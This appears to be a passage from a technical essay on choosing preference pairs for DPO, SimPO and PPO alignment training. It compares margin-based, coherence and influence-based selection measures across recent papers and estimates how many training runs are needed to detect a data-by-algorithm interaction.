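Developers who use this measure keep the pairs with large margins. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese language-model project, describes a recent example. The SFT model wrote four responses to each prompt, a judge model scored them, and the developers paired the best with the worst. For helpfulness data, they kept a pair only if the best response scored above 6 and the worst scored at least 2 points lower. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

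The policy margin uses the policy's implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ instead:

$$M_\pi=|\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)|$$

Here the usual advice is to keep pairs with small margins, because the policy hasn't yet learned to distinguish their responses.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combined the two. In DPO's derivation, the best policy's implicit rewards differ by exactly as much as the reward model's scores. They therefore subtracted the margin the policy already has from the one it should reach, and called the result alignment potential:

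$$M_{AP}=M_R-M_\pi$$

A large value means that the reward model clearly separates the responses but the policy doesn't. The coefficient $\beta$ inside $\hat r_\theta$ sets the balance between the external margin and the policy margin. A very small $\beta$ gives the same ranking as the external margin alone, and a very large one gives the same ranking as the policy margin alone, so developers have to tune it.

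In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) kept the 10% of preference pairs with the lowest signed policy margin. This margin is the $m$ in DPO's gradient, and it is negative when the model prefers the rejected response.

Two papers can mean different things by "policy margin". Before DPO training, the margin is zero for every pair. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using SimPO's implicit reward, the average log-probability per token. Qi and colleagues calculated the margin with another model already trained on preferences.

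The coherence check in *When Data is the Algorithm* tests only whether the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one, and ignores the size of the external margin. In four of the five public datasets examined, an 8-billion-parameter reward model contradicted the label in 20 to 30% of pairs. One of the four was UltraFeedback, even though it was part of the reward model's own training data. The fifth dataset had fewer contradictions. It pairs programs with versions that contain deliberately added bugs, so the better response is usually obvious. A contradiction doesn't prove that the label is wrong, because reward models also make mistakes.

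These measures can conflict. Suppose a reward model scores the yeast answer 3 and the flour answer −1, while the policy favours the flour answer by 3.5. Suppose also that the dataset's average external margin is 2 and its average policy margin is 1.

| Measure | Score of the bread pair | Pairs to keep | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| External margin | 4 | Largest | Keep |
| Policy margin | 3.5 | Smallest | Drop |
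| Alignment potential | 0.5 (average 1) | Largest | Drop |
| Signed policy margin | −3.5 | Lowest | Keep |
| Coherence check | Chosen response scores higher | Any that pass | Keep |

In this example the policy is wrong, so it has a lot to learn from the pair. But a mislabelled pair can produce similar numbers. Huang and colleagues found one in which the reward model favoured a wrong answer by 6.2 points and the policy favoured the right one by 5.5. With signed margins, the remaining gap would be 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and the pair would look very valuable. Alignment potential ignores the signs and gives the pair only 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Ignoring the signs protects the policy from some of the reward model's mistakes, but it also discards pairs like the bread example that could correct the policy's mistakes.

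Their proof doesn't settle which choice is better. It shows that DPO needs less than half as many training steps if it always trains on the pairs with the largest remaining gap. But it covers the signed gap, under which the bread pair would score 7.5 and rank near the top. It also assumes that the rewards are correct and that every response has its own adjustable weight.

### Strong updates and useful updates

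Qi and colleagues justify choosing pairs with low margins by noting that DPO's gradient is small for pairs the policy already ranks confidently. But a large gradient can also move the policy in the wrong direction, as it does when the policy ranks a pair correctly and the label is wrong.

Influence functions also take the direction into account. They estimate how much training on a pair would improve the loss on a separate validation set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, used the simplified form

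$$\mathrm{IF}(d)\approx g_{\mathrm{val}}^{\top}\,g_d$$

where $g_d$ is the gradient of the DPO loss on pair $d$ and $g_{\mathrm{val}}$ is the average gradient on the validation pairs. This is the same product that gives the benefit of a small training step in Wang and colleagues' analysis of learning rates.

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They then divided the pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third separately. Training on the lowest-influence third raised the loss on new pairs and led the models to prefer the rejected responses. The middle third worked best. With the highest third, the loss on new pairs fell at first and then rose, because the margins of a few pairs became very large while many others shrank. The researchers therefore recommend dropping both extremes.

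They also found that influence tends to rise with the signed policy margin, with a correlation of 0.67 for the Llama model. This suggests that the low-margin pairs Qi and colleagues keep are often harmful. Gao, Li and colleagues' results on difficult pairs also suggest this, because a pair with a high DPO loss is a pair with a low signed margin.

The conflict may arise because the margins came from models at different stages of training. Zhang and colleagues measured margins on pairs their models had just trained on, so a pair that still has a negative margin may well be mislabeled. A low margin under a model that has never seen the pair could simply mean that the two responses are close in quality. The studies also measured different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues tracked loss and margins on 300 test pairs in this analysis, while Qi and colleagues compared written answers in their DPO tests.

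Researchers also disagree, more fundamentally, about whether the value of a pair depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it does, and that a pair can help one model and harm another. Qi and colleagues used models from three families to select pairs, and reward models trained on each selection scored similarly on RewardBench (75.9, 74.9 and 75.0). They infer that pairs difficult for one model are generally difficult for all. Both conclusions could be true, because the same pairs can be difficult for two models that learn different amounts from them.

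Measuring a pair's value for a particular model is slow. Calculating influence for 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours with the 1-billion-parameter Llama on one GPU. Zhang and colleagues developed a substitute that takes about 5 minutes, not counting the time to train an extra model on the validation set. It combines the policy margin with the difference between the two models' losses on each pair. They report that training on the 50 to 64% of pairs it selected raised win rates by an average of 13.58% over training on all the data.

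Several measures also depend on the model being trained. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) recalculates the value of each pair during DPO training and drops pairs whose value is negative. It tests this on the original UltraFeedback and on versions with 20% or 40% of the pairs corrupted. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) uses gradients to choose pairs for personalized writing, again with DPO. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) deals with the earlier choice of which responses judges compare, but its theory is also about DPO. *Data-DPO* (2026) updates the target model for one step to learn which examples suit it, but it selects data for SFT, despite its name.

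Work on selecting data for online reinforcement learning started more recently. *GradAlign* (2026) selects training examples by comparing their gradients with those of a small validation set. According to the paper, the usefulness of earlier influence methods for online training is largely unexplored. Its method selects training data for the policy, so it doesn't show which preference pairs make a good reward model for PPO.

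### What the tests covered

| Measure | Training method | Model size | Data | Full PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External margin, policy margin, alignment potential | SimPO and DPO | 8B and 9B | Responses to UltraFeedback prompts | No |
| External margin, coherence check | DPO | 7B and 8B | HelpSteer3 | No |
| Coherence check with other filters | DPO | Eight models, 1B to 8B | Mixture of five public datasets | No |
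| Signed policy margin | Reward-model training and DPO | 2B and 8B | SHP, Skywork, UltraFeedback, RLHFlow | No |
| Influence and its substitute | DPO and SLiC, a related method | 0.6B and 1B in the analysis above | UltraFeedback | No |

The tests of the signed policy margin come closest to PPO, because they include reward-model training. Qi and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model and, separately, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 policy with DPO. The table gives the score after training on the selected tenth of the pairs minus the score after training on all the pairs or on a random tenth. The reward-model scores come from RewardBench, and the DPO scores are length-adjusted scores from AlpacaEval 2.

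| Dataset | Reward model, against all pairs | Reward model, against random | DPO, against all pairs | DPO, against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | +0.5 | +1.7 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Skywork | −2.2 | +4.0 | +2.4 | +1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | −0.6 | +3.1 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| RLHFlow | −0.4 | +1.3 | +1.1 | +1.3 |

The selected pairs beat a random tenth of the dataset in all eight comparisons, which is good evidence that the measure captures something useful. Whether they beat the full dataset depends on the training method. On Skywork, a developer would use all the pairs to train a reward model but only the selected tenth for DPO. Most of the drop in the reward model's score was in reasoning, where it scored 61.4 with the selected pairs and 83.5 with all of them.

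The models and benchmarks changed along with the algorithm, so the algorithm alone may not explain this apparent rank reversal. Shorter training could also explain part of DPO's gain, since even a random tenth of Skywork gave better results than the full dataset. A higher RewardBench score often doesn't lead to a better policy after PPO, so the reward-model results can't replace a PPO run.

Huang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they used two training objectives with the same models and benchmarks. They started with 10,000 pairs and added another 10,000 from one of three sources. The first was ordinary UltraFeedback prompts. For the other two, the model rewrote prompts and answered them, and the researchers selected pairs by external margin for one source and by alignment potential for the other. The scores are win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult open-ended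 questions.

| Added pairs | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, SimPO | Gemma 2 9B, DPO | Gemma 2 9B, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UltraFeedback | 35.0 | 28.5 | 56.4 | 53.5 |
| New, by external margin | 31.4 | 32.6 | 56.0 | 61.0 |
| New, by alignment potential | 35.4 | 34.6 | 56.6 | 60.9 |

With Llama, the new pairs selected by external margin did 3.6 points worse than ordinary pairs under DPO but 4.1 points better under SimPO. The difference between the two kinds of pairs shifted by 7.7 points, although both algorithms train directly on stored pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, the ranking also reversed for Llama, from 2.7 points worse under DPO to 5.4 points better under SimPO after adjusting for length, but it did not reverse for Gemma.

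The table has one score per condition and no error estimates. Arena-Hard has 500 questions, so each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, and an interaction could have a standard error of about 4. The two objectives may also have needed different settings for the different data. Still, alignment potential did at least as well as the external margin in every column except the last, where it was 0.1 points behind. Its advantage in the other columns ranged from 0 to 4 points, so even this fairly consistent measure doesn't help every model equally.

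Results for the external margin also depend on the dataset. In *When Data is the Algorithm*'s HelpSteer3 experiment, keeping only the pairs with the largest gaps lowered the average score on two benchmark collections by 0.9 points for Llama and 0.6 for Qwen. Keeping only coherent pairs raised it by 0.5 and 0.3. (The paper reports slightly larger changes, but its averages don't match the scores they were calculated from.) The large-gap filter discarded 60% of the pairs, so some of the drop may come from having less data.

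A larger comparison in the paper is unreliable. One column lists scores for a filter that combines large reward gaps with good prompts, but they are all identical to the scores for a different dataset in another table.

The mix of tasks may matter more than any of these scores. The researchers selected 170,000 pairs with good prompts, coherent labels and high-scoring chosen responses from five public datasets. The eight models' average scores were between 0.5 points lower and 0.9 points higher with this selection than with the Tülu 3 preference data, the best of the five datasets for every model. After the researchers added 20,000 pairs, mostly mathematics and code, average scores were 1.1 to 2.5 points higher than with Tülu 3. However, they chose the additions after seeing which benchmark scores had fallen, so a test on new benchmarks might show a smaller gain.

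### How many runs an interaction takes

Testing whether the better selection of pairs depends on the algorithm requires measuring an interaction, which takes far more training runs than measuring an average effect. Suppose researchers train $n$ models for each combination of two datasets and two algorithms, and scores within each combination have a standard deviation of $s$. Each of the four average scores then has a variance of $s^2/n$.

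The main effect of the data is dataset A's average advantage over both algorithms. It is half the sum of two differences, so its variance is a quarter of $4s^2/n$. The interaction is the difference between those two differences, without the division by two, so its variance is the full $4s^2/n$. The standard errors are

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{main}}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{interaction}}=\frac{2s}{\sqrt n}$$

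Detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size. For an interaction of $I$ points to be two standard errors from zero, the experiment needs $n=16s^2/I^2$ runs per combination, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs of the same combination.

Two standard errors is also a low bar. If the true interaction is exactly that large, chance will push the estimate below the bar about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, it must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. These are the requirements for a one-point interaction:

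| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per combination, 2 standard errors | Total | Runs per combination, 80% chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 6 | 24 | 12 | 48 |
| 2 points | 64 | 256 | 126 | 504 |

Both standard deviations are plausible. Runs of the same PPO setup in Ivison and colleagues' paper differed by 0.5 points, which fits the smaller value, and two of Li's corrected DPO runs differed by 4 points, which fits the larger.

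More runs reduce the noise from training, but they don't remove the uncertainty from the limited number of test questions. Using the same questions for every model cancels some of it.

### Model size and separate tuning

Adding a second policy size and a second reward-model size makes the experiment three times as large. DPO has no reward model, so there are three training methods: DPO, PPO with a small reward model and PPO with a large one. Two datasets, two policy sizes and three methods make 12 combinations. If the standard deviation is 0.6, six runs per combination make 72 runs in total, while 64 runs per combination would make 768.

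These runs would show whether the data and the algorithm interact at each policy size. Testing whether that interaction changes with size requires comparing two interactions, which doubles the variance to $8s^2/n$ and so doubles the number of runs needed. Detecting a one-point change would take 12 runs per combination if the standard deviation is 0.6, or 128 if it is 2. The totals would be 144 and 1,536 runs, half of them with the larger policy.

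Each combination also needs its own training settings. Trying six settings once in each of the 12 combinations adds 72 runs. Reusing one combination's settings for the others takes fewer runs, but it can make an interaction appear where none exists, or hide a real one. In this invented example, the researchers either tune every combination separately or train on dataset B with the settings that suit dataset A.

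| Case | A's advantage under DPO | A's advantage under PPO | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case, tuned separately | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| First case, A's settings reused | +6 | +3 | 3 |
| Second case, tuned separately | +3 | −1 | 4 |
| Second case, A's settings reused | +3 | +3 | 0 |

In the first case, the reused settings lower dataset B's score by 3 points under DPO and create an interaction. In the second, they lower its score by 4 points under PPO and hide a rank reversal. Real effects can be this complicated, since Wang and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate could reverse the order of two datasets.

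*When Data is the Algorithm* used the same settings for every dataset with a given model, with the stated aim of making the comparison fair. But the datasets differ greatly in size. With 128 pairs per update, one pass over the 272,898 Tülu 3 pairs takes about 2,130 updates, while one pass over HelpSteer's 10,681 prompts takes only about 83 if each prompt provides one pair. HelpSteer's weak results could therefore partly reflect short training, and a higher learning rate or more passes might have helped.

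### A more decisive test

A better experiment would use one pool of prompts with several responses to each. Researchers would build a dataset for each measure by using it to choose one pair of responses per prompt, and build another by choosing the pairs at random. All the datasets would then have the same prompts and the same number of pairs, so differences in subject or dataset size couldn't explain the results.

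The researchers would train policies with DPO on each dataset. For PPO, they would fit new reward models to the same pairs and use the same prompts for every policy. They would repeat this with two policy sizes from one model family, give every combination an equal tuning budget, and use new random seeds for the final runs. They should not evaluate the finished policies with the reward model that helped choose the pairs, because its scores would favour policies trained on those pairs.

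Comparing three datasets (pairs with large external margins, pairs with low signed policy margins, and random pairs) would require 18 combinations. Six runs of each would make 108 final runs, and trying six settings for each combination would add another 108. A pilot with several repeated runs of DPO and PPO at the smaller size would show whether the standard deviation is closer to 0.6 or 2 points, and so whether six runs per combination are enough.
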